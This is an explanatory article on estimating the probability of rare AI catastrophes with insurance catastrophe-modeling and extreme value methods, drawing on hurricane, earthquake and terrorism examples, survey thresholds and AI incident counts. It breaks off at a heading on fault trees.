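# Estimating the probability of rare AI catastrophes with the methods of catastrophe modeling

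## What a catastrophe model is, and what counts as an AI catastrophe

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters and the loss from each to estimate how often losses of a given size occur. Insurers use such models for hurricanes, earthquakes, floods, terrorism and cyberattacks, which strike any one place so seldom that a company can learn little about the next one from its own claims. People who try to forecast severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have even less data, because they have no record of AI disasters on the scale they fear. Yet legislators, insurers and AI developers already make decisions that depend on how likely such disasters are.

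An AI catastrophe is a severe, large-scale harm that AI causes or enables. That definition covers anything from a very expensive lawsuit to human extinction, so a probability of "AI catastrophe" means little without a stated minimum number of deaths or dollars lost.

### From claims history to simulation

From the 1930s, American insurers managed windstorm risk by sticking pins in maps to mark the properties they covered, so that no single storm could hit too many of them. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the modeling company AIR Worldwide, recount that the work was slow and big storms were scarce, and that by the 1960s and 1970s most companies had let the practice lapse and were estimating potential losses from their limited claims experience instead. Meanwhile, people were moving to the coast, and the population density of the southeast Atlantic shore rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990.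 According to Insurance Journal's *From Pin Maps to the World Wide Web* (2001), the industry dismissed the Anchorage earthquake of 1964 and Hurricane Camille in 1969 as random events in places where few people lived.

In the mid-1960s, Don Friedman, a researcher at the Travelers Insurance Company, led a team that simulated inland and coastal flood risk by computer for a task force appointed by Congress, according to a timeline by NIST, the US standards institute. In *Insurance and the Natural Hazards* (1972), he explained why past damage is a poor guide to future damage. The stock of buildings changes, whether an old storm hit or missed a town was partly luck, and the few decades of data that an insurer usually has may or may not include a severe event. He argued that the useful question about the 1906 San Francisco earthquake was what it would cost if it struck the present-day city. So he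 estimated the damage that 170 years of recorded earthquakes would do to the 625,000 dwellings then standing in the San Francisco area, shifted the path of an intense hurricane back and forth across Louisiana, and generated 25-year sequences of synthetic losses. *Foundation and Development of Natural Catastrophe Modeling*, a scholarly history of the field, ranks him as arguably its chief pioneer, but Travelers used his hurricane model only for internal projections.

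Karen Clark turned the idea into a product. In the mid-1980s her employer, Commercial Union Assurance, told her to work out its probable maximum losses, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Karen Clark Model Citizen* (2012). Her paper *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986) returned to the San Francisco example. The 1906 earthquake caused losses of $364 million, or about $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, and some estimates of a repeat exceeded $30 billion. The remaining difference, a factor of nearly seven, came from what people had built since 1906. Her alternative was a hurricane model that used 86 years of weather records, including 113 hurricane landfalls, to simulate 2,000 years of storms over the properties insured at the time. In 1987 she founded Applied Insurance Research (later AIR Worldwide) and brought out the first commercial hurricane model.

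Clark conceded in the same paper that no data existed to check the model's main output, the distribution of annual losses. A modeler could test whether the simulated storms resembled real ones and, less easily, whether the damage assumptions held, but could be no more confident in the result than in those assumptions.

Insurers came to accept catastrophe models because of Hurricane Andrew, which struck south Florida on August 24, 1992. Within hours, AIR estimated insured losses at $13 billion. Accounts of the estimate differ. Churney and Ma write that losses "could reach as high as" that figure, while Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that they could exceed it. Insured losses eventually came to about $15.5 billion. Clark told Business Insurance that before the storm, people had thought the worst case was about $7 billion. Andrew helped push 11 insurers into insolvency.

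AIR made its estimate after landfall, when it knew where the storm had struck and how hard, so the episode tested the steps that turn a known storm into a loss estimate. It gave almost no evidence of how often such storms occur, which is the harder part of the problem. Churney and Ma point out that AIR's catalog already held Florida hurricanes with insured losses above $40 billion, and that Andrew fell well within the company's expectations. But nearly any storm would have fit within a catalog that wide, and one event cannot confirm an annual rate, although Andrew did refute the $7 billion ceiling.

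Three months later, Clark (1992) told insurers in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* not to treat the storm as a freak event. Its winds had been nearly identical to those of Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989. The storms differed in where they hit, and Dade County alone had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina. Clark wrote that a severe storm of the same class hitting Long Island and New England could cost over $20 billion. The insurance industry then quickly adopted catastrophe models, which later had large failures of their own, including with Hurricane Katrina.

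### The four parts of the model

A catastrophe model works through hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial terms, in that order. *Catastrophe Risk* (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025), a handbook chapter for actuaries, also counts four components, but it splits the hazard in two and treats exposure as an input.

The hazard part begins with an event set, a list of simulated disasters, each with an annual rate. For a hurricane, the list gives the landfall point, peak wind speed and storm size. Modelers base the rates on historical statistics where there is enough data, and on scientific studies and expert opinion where there isn't, as with earthquakes and terrorist attacks. The model then calculates the intensity of each event at each place it reaches. Clark's 1986 version calculated the maximum wind speed in every zip code, which fell with distance from the band of strongest winds and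 with the hours since landfall.

Exposure is the people, property or systems that an event could harm. An insurer records it in a file that lists each building's location, replacement value, construction and age. Small errors in this file matter a great deal, because a few hundred yards can determine whether a storm surge reaches a house. The quality of the file also varies by country. French insurers, for example, typically record the number of rooms in a home but not its value.

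A vulnerability function then relates the intensity of the event to the share of the exposure that is damaged. At a given wind speed the average house might lose a tenth of its value, but individual losses can range from nothing to the whole value, and a good model includes that spread in its later calculations. Vulnerability functions have less evidence behind them than any other part of the model. Even for hurricanes in Florida, where insurers have provided claims data, a model needs thousands of separate functions for different kinds of building, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that most of them rest on expert judgement.

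The last step applies the financial terms of the insurance policy. If a storm does $100,000 of damage to a house and the policy has a $10,000 deductible, the insurer loses $90,000, minus whatever it recovers from its reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). This step is mostly arithmetic, though after a very large disaster builders and materials run short, and repairs can cost more than the buildings were worth beforehand.

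The first three parts apply to AI fairly easily, at least in theory. The hazard might be a flaw in a widely used AI model, the exposure might be the hospitals and banks that depend on it, and the vulnerability might be the share of their operations that would stop. The financial part isn't needed when the concern is deaths rather than insurance claims.

### What comes out, with a worked example

The first output is an event loss table, with one row for each simulated disaster. A real table has many thousands of rows, but the invented one below has four. Its two right-hand columns are calculated from the first two.

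| Annual rate | Loss | Contribution to average annual loss | Return period of a loss this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $1 billion | $0.10 billion | about 8 years |
| 0.02 | $10 billion | $0.20 billion | about 39 years |
| 0.005 | $50 billion | $0.25 billion | about 167 years |
| 0.001 | $200 billion | $0.20 billion | about 1,000 years |

The average annual loss is the mean loss per year over all simulated years. To find it, multiply each loss by its rate and add up the products:

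0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 + 0.005 × 50 + 0.001 × 200 = 0.75

So the average is $0.75 billion a year, and 60% of it comes from the two rarest events.

The exceedance probability is the chance that loss in a year is greater than a stated amount. In the table, the bottom two rows give a combined rate of 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006 a year for losses of $50 billion or more. If events occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.006), very close to 0.6%. The return period is one divided by that probability, about 167 years. The chance is the same every year, including the year after a disaster, so the return period does not mean that 167 years will pass before such a loss.

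To turn event rates into yearly losses, the modeler simulates, say, 10,000 years and records which events fall in each. The result is a year loss table. With these rates, about 8,800 of the 10,000 years would have no loss, and about 70 would have two or more events. Because some years have more than one event, modelers draw two exceedance curves, an occurrence curve for the largest single loss in a year and an aggregate curve for the year's total. The two curves nearly coincide for earthquakes, but the totals can be much higher for tornadoes and windstorms.

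Insurers and regulators usually use only one or two points on the curve. In the United States, Clark and colleagues report, the usual points are the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 year losses; in Europe the 1-in-200 is more common. In the table above, the 1-in-100 year loss is $10 billion and the 1-in-200 year loss is $50 billion, so a company that moved from the first standard to the second would need five times the funds. Neither standard covers the $200 billion event, which accounts for more than a quarter of the average loss.

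The example also shows how claims history can understate expected losses. An insurer with 30 years of perfect records has a probability of e^(−0.18), or about 84%, of having seen neither of the two rarest events. Its records would then show an average loss of around $0.3 billion a year, well under half the true figure, with no sign that anything was missing. Clark's 1986 results show the same pattern. In one zone of Louisiana, at least 90% of simulated years had no hurricane loss, yet the expected loss on about $80 million of insured property was about $81,000 a year.

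The rates themselves could still be wrong. If the $200 billion event has an annual rate of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the average annual loss rises from $0.75 billion to $0.95 billion. Fifty years of observation would hardly help to tell the two rates apart, because the event would most likely not occur in that time under either one (the chance of no occurrence is about 95% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher). Clark and colleagues advise readers to treat an exceedance curve as a "fuzzy area" rather than a line, and the uncertainty is greatest in the tail, which holds the rare, very large losses.

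### The thresholds in use for AI catastrophe

Insurers use the lowest threshold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to insure AI agents, uses "catastrophic" for losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, the level at which private cover becomes scarce or very expensive. It calls losses above $50 billion "societal-scale", and notes that many people in AI policy mean this larger class when they say "catastrophic". Two people who describe a risk as catastrophic can therefore mean losses that differ by a factor of a hundred.

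California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold for catastrophe at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The full definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, also requires that the harm arise from a single incident and that the model have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user. An accident that a faulty AI system caused in some other way would not count, even if it killed more than 50 people.

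Surveys of experts set higher thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who judged 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss between 2025 and 2030. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey in May and June 2026, also uses $100 billion but pairs it with only 50 deaths. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) gave it 70%.

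Extinction is the most extreme AI catastrophe. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

| Source of the threshold | Deaths | Dollars | Period |
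|---|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues, "catastrophic" | none given | about hundreds of millions | none |
| Trout and colleagues, "societal-scale" | none given | over $50 billion | none |
| California SB 53 | more than 50, counting serious injuries | over $1 billion in property damage | none |
| Forecasting Research Institute | at least 50 | $100 billion | to the end of 2050 |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | more than 1 million | over $100 billion | 2025–2030 |
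| 2023 survey of AI researchers | extinction, or similar disempowerment | none given | none |

Most of these definitions can be met by either deaths or financial losses, and the two thresholds are seldom equally hard to reach. Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of deaths or casualties gives about $20 million per casualty in the California law, $2 billion per death in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, and $100,000 per death in the survey of 272 experts. A forecaster should therefore think mainly about the 50 deaths when answering the Institute's question, and mainly about the money when answering the survey, because a $100 billion loss is within ordinary experience and a million deaths from one technology in five years is not. Natural disasters alone cost the world about $327 billion in 2024, by a Munich Re estimate that Clark and colleagues cite.

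Whether an event reaches a dollar threshold also depends on which losses are counted. Trout and colleagues put the direct loss of life and property in the attacks of September 11, 2001 at $56 billion in today's money, and the total cost, including lost economic output, at about $150 billion. The attacks therefore pass a $100 billion threshold only if indirect losses are included.

In the worked table, the chance of a catastrophe next year depends heavily on the threshold, even though the four events and their rates stay the same. At the insurers' threshold, every row counts as a catastrophe and the chance is about 12%. At "more than $1 billion", the first row no longer counts and the chance is 2.6%. At $100 billion, it is 0.1%.

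### Why a probability of doom is not an exceedance curve

Public argument about AI risk often relies on a single figure, the speaker's "probability of doom", or p(doom). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some well-known ones. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, spoke in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something "goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Bengio and Amodei may be more worried than the researchers, but comparing these figures with the researchers' 5% doesn't establish that, because neither "catastrophic" nor "on the scale of human civilization" specifies a number of deaths. An outcome that kills a hundred million people could satisfy both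 phrases without coming near extinction.

An exceedance curve plots severity along one axis and gives, for every size of loss, the probability of a loss at least that large. A forecast of extinction gives only one point on the curve, at the extreme right. It omits the rest, including the range where insurers write policies and California's law applies. Two forecasters could both put extinction at 5% and still want quite different precautions, because one thinks a disaster that kills a million people is ten times as likely as extinction and the other thinks anything short of extinction is improbable.

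The other axis is probability per year, but p(doom) estimates usually don't specify a period. A 10% chance of extinction could mean about 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years, or about 0.1% a year over a century. Grace and colleagues asked the question in several wordings, one of them limited to the next 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey stresses that all the wordings drew similar answers, with medians of 5% or in one case 10%, and takes this as a sign that the finding is robust. It is at least as plausible that respondents paid little attention to the period, since a risk over all time should be larger than the risk over a century unless nearly all the danger falls in that century.

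If the danger lies in a single transition, the arrival of AI systems much more capable than people, then a constant annual rate would misdescribe it, because the transition would not recur every year like hurricane season. A forecaster could still date the risk, rather than give one undated number, by estimating a separate probability for 2027, 2028 and each year after, and letting these rise and fall.

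A catastrophe model also has a list of events, which p(doom) lacks. The modeler gets the curve by adding up the events' rates row by row, so anyone who doubts the total can find the row to dispute. (Statisticians can also fit a curve directly to past losses, but a loss record is itself a list of events.) A critic of a 20% p(doom) cannot tell whether it stands for engineered pandemics, AI systems that escape human control, or a general unease. When a new safeguard makes one of these events less likely, nobody can say how much the 20% should fall.

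The survey of 272 experts comes closest to filling all three gaps. For each of 24 risks, MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* shows how respondents spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, which gives a rough severity curve for 2025–2030. Its main weakness is that the risks are overlapping themes, such as "inequality & unemployment", rather than events. Respondents gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The chance of at least one such outcome by 2030 would be above 85% if those 18 risks were independent, but could be little more than 10% if they all described the same underlying disaster.

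In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance most of the ways their machines fail, but that this isn't possible for a general-purpose AI system because it works in open-ended settings. This makes it hard to draw up a proper list of possible AI catastrophes, a problem hurricane modelers never faced. The paper also finds that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without giving their probabilities, and that the field has not agreed on the best method for estimating them.

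## Loss records and the statistics of extremes

The most direct way to draw an exceedance curve is to fit it to past losses, without simulating any events. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, supplies the formulas for fitting the curve and for extending it beyond the largest loss on record. Hydrologists, seismologists and insurers use it. The method needs many large losses, and the disaster being estimated has to come from the same process that produced them. AI has not yet caused enough such losses, and even once it has, an AI catastrophe may come from a different process.

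### Fitting the tail

The standard technique, peaks over threshold, begins by discarding most of the data. The analyst picks a threshold, drops every loss below it and fits a curve to the rest, because thousands of small losses would otherwise dominate the fit while carrying little information about the large ones. The curve is usually the generalized Pareto distribution, which approximates the tail of a wide range of distributions once the threshold is high enough. Given that a loss has passed the threshold, the chance that it exceeds some larger size x is:

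P(loss > x) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the threshold. The scale, σ, is in the same units as the loss and reflects how far losses typically exceed the threshold. The shape, ξ, determines how slowly the probability falls as x grows. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). Multiplying the probability by the number of losses per year above u gives the annual rate of losses larger than x.

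If the shape ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u − σ/ξ. If it is positive, losses have no upper limit and very large ones stay fairly likely, which statisticians call a heavy tail. The variance is infinite when ξ is above 0.5. When ξ is above 1, the mean is infinite too, so there is no finite average annual loss, and an insurer's average of past claims would jump with each new record loss.

If the threshold and scale are both 1 and the shape is 0.5, the chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds 100 is (1 + 0.5 × 99)^(−2), or about 0.04%. At a shape of 1, it is 1%. If two losses a year pass the threshold, a loss above 100 has a return period of about 1,300 years at a shape of 0.5 and 50 years at a shape of 1.

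The two cases are hard to tell apart with ordinary data. The chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds 5 is 11% at the lower shape and 20% at the higher one. Among 20 such losses, an analyst would therefore expect about two above 5 in the first case and four in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### Attacks as deadly as 9/11

Terrorism is a well-studied test of the method on disasters that people cause deliberately. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how likely the world was to see an attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people by the count they used. They took data on 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, removed 9/11, and estimated its probability from the rest. The deadliest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings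 in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people.

Their main model was a power law, which is a generalized Pareto distribution with its scale tied to the threshold, so only the shape has to be fitted. The record held 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths. Above that threshold, the chance of exceeding a given size was roughly proportional to the size raised to the power −1.4, which corresponds to a shape of about 0.7. The chance that one of these attacks would kill at least 2,749 people was therefore (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 0.04%. Across all 994 attacks, the expected number of that size or larger was 0.38, and the chance of at least one was 32%.

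Clauset and Woodard allowed for uncertainty in the fit by drawing 10,000 random samples from the record, with replacement, and refitting the model to each. The average probability was 30%, or 35% when they also chose a new threshold for every sample. The stretched exponential and log-normal curves fitted the data about as well and gave probabilities of 19% and 11%. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the probability was 11–35% and that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier.

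The journal printed "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events" with six commentaries, some of which reached very different answers from the same data. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the generalized Pareto distribution with a free scale parameter at thresholds of 10, 50 and 100 deaths. As the threshold rose, the shape parameter fell from 0.56 to 0.34 to −0.03, and the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack also fell. The table compares their three fits with the four from the original paper.

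| Model | Deaths needed to count | Attacks in the tail | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | at least 10 | 994 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law | chosen anew for each sample | varies | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | at least 10 | 994 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | at least 10 | 994 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Generalized Pareto | more than 10 | 853 | 9% | 3–18% |
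| Generalized Pareto | more than 50 | 102 | 1% | 0–7% |
| Generalized Pareto | more than 100 | 33 | about 0 | 0–0.2% |

A low threshold includes ordinary events that may not follow the tail's formula, which biases the fit, while a high threshold leaves too few events for a precise fit. Reich and Porter prefer the higher thresholds and question whether 853 events are really comparable to 9/11. They compare the problem to extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most of the data but tropical storms produce most of the extremes.

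Mohler (2013) found a similar weakness in the figures for explosives, which Clauset and Woodard had given a 37% chance of a 9/11-sized attack, the highest of any weapon type. Their curve fitted the middle of the data well but missed the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings. When Mohler let the slope change at 80 deaths, the estimate dropped to about 4%, though he chose the break by eye and the statistical evidence for it was modest. He also calculated that, under the original power law, the worst attack in a record of that length would have a 5% chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance of killing more than about 37,000. It is hard to see how one attack with knives or guns could kill that many people.

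Clauset and Woodard (2013) replied that flexible curves can overfit as a higher threshold shrinks the sample, and that there is no settled way to compare fits that use different amounts of data. They also favored the power law because it was the only candidate with published explanations of why attack sizes would follow it. The critics have the stronger argument about 853 comparable events. But the fit at their highest threshold uses 33 attacks and assigns almost no probability to an event that happened, so it is a poor basis for planning.

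The error bars are not always reliable. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the original method on artificial data with a known answer. In four of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained the truth about 90% of the time, but in the other two they did so only 64% and 71% of the time. The estimate also depends on the database. Clauset and Woodard repeated their analysis on the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly and includes a massacre of 1,180 refugees in Rwanda. Their estimate rose to 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

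They also made a forecast for 2012–2021, this time with 9/11 in the data. If about 2,000 deadly attacks occurred each year, as in 2007, the chance of another 9/11-sized attack was 19–46%, depending on the curve. With 400 a year it was 4–12%, and with 10,000 a year 64–94%. No such attack occurred. The deadliest attack since 9/11, according to Vision of Humanity's *Deadliest terror groups in 2024*, was the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, which killed 1,200 people. The middle scenario gave a 54–81% chance of no 9/11-sized attack in the decade, so the outcome is consistent with that forecast but is only a weak test of it.

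The frequency of attacks affected the forecast more than the choice of curve did, and frequency is hard to predict. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), from a research center at the University of Maryland, counts nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014, including those that killed nobody, and about 8,500 in 2019. So even with thousands of events on record, the estimated probability of an attack only six times larger than the next worst ranged from nearly zero to about one half. A forecaster estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills a million people would have to extrapolate much further with much less data.

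### What an empty record shows

There have been no AI disasters on the scale that most worries forecasters, so modelers have no past events to fit. An empty record still rules out very high rates. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/T a year.

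ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, so chatbots have been widely used for about four years. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one catastrophe every 16 months. Ruling out rates above 0.01 a year, or one a century, would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

Serious forecasts lie far below that bound. For example, the 62% chance that the median expert gave the Forecasting Research Institute comes to about 4% a year if spread evenly to the end of 2050. At that rate, four years without a catastrophe had an 85% chance of happening. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is therefore very weak evidence that the experts are too worried. It is no evidence for the experts' forecast either, since a rate of zero fits the record slightly better.

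The bound also fails if the rate rises. White (2013), in another of the terrorism commentaries, gives the example of American presidents. None was assassinated before 1865, so a forecaster in 1864 would have calculated an upper bound of about 0.04 assassinations a year from some 75 years without one. Assassins killed three presidents in the next 37 years, about 0.08 a year, or twice the bound. By White's calculation, a forecaster looking back from 1902 would have expected about five more in the twentieth century, but there was one. AI systems change much faster than presidential security did, so a forecaster can infer even less about the next year from older years without a catastrophe. For extinction, the record would be empty whatever the true rate, because nobody would survive to record the event.

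### Counting AI incidents

Smaller AI harms do leave a record. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from media reports and public submissions. Its total is a minimum, because it misses events that nobody reports. Trout and colleagues, whose report on insuring AI agents uses the database, describe two opposing biases. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports even if nothing has become more dangerous, but individual failures stop being news as AI becomes routine. They suspect that the second effect is much larger. Companies also have an obvious reason to keep their own failures quiet.

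Estimating a rate of incidents also requires a measure of how much AI is used. Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven, but nobody publishes an equivalent measure for AI, so Trout and colleagues built a rough one for 2023–2025. Their incident index averages four series: reports of incidents with generative AI in the database, lawsuits over such systems, disclosures from OpenAI, and disclosures from Anthropic. The disclosures include banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which is counted twice. Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in its first year, usually 2023.

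Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year. By 2025 the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to about 20% of its 2023 level. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series in every possible combination, and it fell in all but one version. That version left out both the database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute its result to missing data for 2023.

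These checks are weaker than 44 out of 45 sounds. All the versions share most of their data, and leaving out a series does nothing about a bias that affects the series that remain. The size of the fall also depends heavily on which incidents are compared with which kind of use:

| Incidents | Usage | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Final ratio, with the first year at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
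| AI Incident Database reports | business spending on models | about 2 times | 25 times | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | business spending on models | about 3 times | 25 times | 12.1% |
| OpenAI moderation actions and reports | messages to ChatGPT | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 87.5% |

The last row covers only 2024 to 2025, but it is the only one in which both numbers come from the same company. It shows by far the smallest improvement. Greater investment in detection could explain this, because a company that looks harder finds more violations. Limited press attention could equally explain why reports to the public database only roughly doubled while usage rose about 19-fold on the combined index. If the share of incidents that reached the database had dropped to about a ninth of its earlier level, the true rate per use would not have changed.

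Even if AI became safer per use, total harm could still have grown. The incident index rose to nearly four times its 2023 level. Growth in use also weakens the upper bound on the catastrophe rate that can be inferred from a record with no catastrophes. If the danger is proportional to use, and use grew steadily, then the three years from 2023 to 2025 amount to only about 1.3 years of use at the 2025 level. Three years without a catastrophe would then rule out only rates above about 2.3 a year at that level of use, instead of rates above 1 a year.

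None of this supports an extrapolation to catastrophe. Peaks-over-threshold fitting requires the size of every loss, but the incident index only counts incidents. A banned account, a copyright suit and a death each add one to their own series. The index also mixes actual harms with attempts that a company stopped. Trout and colleagues say that the ratio doesn't show the absolute level of risk or the distribution of losses. They think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025, which could be true even if the average rate fell.

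Better records would fix part of the problem. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their incident data and governments to require disclosure of severe cases. With a dollar value or death toll for each case, consistent rules for inclusion and a measure of exposure, an analyst could fit the tail of the loss distribution and estimate the chance of, say, a $50 million loss from a business chatbot. The estimate would soon be out of date, since by Trout and colleagues' figures the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Reich and Porter's question about thunderstorms would also remain. An analyst can't use a thousand mishandled refunds to estimate how often someone will use AI to build a biological weapon, because the two have almost no causes in common. The statistics are more promising for the outputs of a single AI model, which researchers can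 sample in huge numbers.

### Borrowing a distribution from something similar

When a new process has no loss record, an analyst can start from the record of an older process that resembles it. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes two ways to do this for AI. One is to assume that the AI system performs like the process it replaces, then refit the curve as data on the AI system come in. The other adds a small chance of a much worse failure:

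F_AI(t) = (1 − ε)F(t) + εG(t)

F(t) is the probability that a loss in the older process is no greater than t. G(t) is the same probability under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a generalized Pareto with a positive shape parameter, and ε is the probability that a loss comes from G instead of F. An expert chooses ε and the shape parameter of G and can revise them.

Perrier demonstrates the idea on an invented logistics company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. For warehouse picking, the AI version cuts the usual average time from 10 units to 8 but has about a 2% chance of an extreme delay. He links the three stages in two ways. When he treats their outcomes as correlated quantities, using AI at every stage lowers the average total from 13.0 to 11.8 but raises the average of the worst 5% of cases from 50 to 63. When he treats each stage as moving between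 working and failed states, AI raises the average total from 39.6 to 43.9 and the average of the worst 5% from 130 to 211.

Perrier built the heavier tail into the model, so these results don't show that AI produces one. In the forecasting stage, the rare "large" errors aren't even extreme, since they average 3.7 while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. The example is still useful because it shows that a company could save money on most days and still face a worse disaster, and that the result depends on how the modeler connects the stages.

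A more serious problem is that, for catastrophic losses, the formula mostly expresses expert judgement in statistical form. For a loss far beyond anything in the older process, the borrowed part contributes almost nothing, so the probability is effectively ε times the tail of G, and both ε and G are expert guesses. With ε at 2%, and the threshold and scale of G both at 1, the chance of a loss above 100 is about 0.0008% at a shape of 0.5 and 0.02% at a shape of 1. Refitting on new data mainly improves the estimates for everyday losses, because those make up most of the new data. The approach makes sense for a warehouse robot that replaces a well-documented machine, where the losses of interest are not much bigger than those on record.

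The terrorism record is the natural analogue for AI-assisted attacks. If AI only made attacks more frequent, Clauset and Woodard's model could account for the change. Their power-law forecast rises from 12% to 46% when there are five times as many attacks. But AI might also make each attack deadlier, which would change the shape of the tail by an amount that can't be estimated from attacks that predate AI. The record also contains few attacks with the weapons that cause the most concern. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of a 9/11-sized chemical or biological attack between 1968 and 2007 at 2.3%, with a 90% interval from 0 to 8.5%, because such attacks were rare at every size. An analyst who used that estimate would still need other evidence of how much AI helps the attacker.

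## Models built from chains of causes

When there have been too few disasters to fit a curve to, a modeler can break the disaster into the steps that lead to it and estimate each one separately. Few major hurricanes have struck New York, but meteorologists have good data on where storms form, how they turn and how fast they weaken over land, and a modeler can combine these to estimate how often a major hurricane will hit the city. Nuclear engineers have used the same method for reactor meltdowns, and researchers are now trying it on AI-assisted cyberattacks and on loss of control over AI. The method works only if there is better evidence about the steps than about the whole disaster, and if the modeler knows how the steps depend on one another.

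### Storms and earthquakes that have not happened

Many hurricane models simulate a storm's whole life, not just its landfall. Vickery, Skerlj and Twisdale (2000) set out an influential version in *Simulation of Hurricane Risk in the U.S. Using Empirical Track Model*. The program takes a starting point from the historical record and moves the storm forward six hours at a time. At each step, equations fitted to past storms in that part of the ocean give the likely change in heading and speed, a random draw adds variation, and the sea temperature helps set the new intensity. Over many simulated years, this produces realistic storms on paths that no recorded storm took. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (Gao, 2026) reports that modelers typically expand a few hundred historical records into tens of thousands of simulated events.

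A warm sea can supply a storm with only so much energy, so meteorologists can calculate a rough maximum wind speed for a given sea temperature. A modeler can then include storms stronger than any yet observed and still cap their strength, whereas a fitted curve with a positive shape parameter has no upper limit.

Earthquake modelers have two main sources for their rates. One is the Gutenberg–Richter law, which relates the size of earthquakes to their frequency:

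log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or larger, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. Each extra unit of magnitude therefore makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. A region with one earthquake a year of magnitude 5 or more should have one of magnitude 7 or more about every century, and one of magnitude 8 or more about every thousand years. The relation stops holding above some magnitude, because the size of a fault limits the size of the earthquakes it can produce.

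The other source is the fault itself. If its two sides move past each other at 20 millimeters a year, and a large earthquake releases 5 meters of built-up slip, then large earthquakes must happen about once every 250 years on average, provided that nothing else releases the strain. Geologists can measure the yearly movement, so they can estimate a rate for an earthquake that nobody has recorded.

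Gao objects that companies build existing event sets separately for each region and type of disaster, then specify by hand how the disasters are correlated. Gao proposes instead to run an AI weather model on its own output for decades and pick the extreme events out of the simulated weather. Gao's trial covered only 50 years. AI weather models also tend to smooth out the most intense peaks. Gao would correct for this afterwards, partly with extreme value theory, which would bring back the problem of fitting a tail to sparse data.

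### Fault trees, event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

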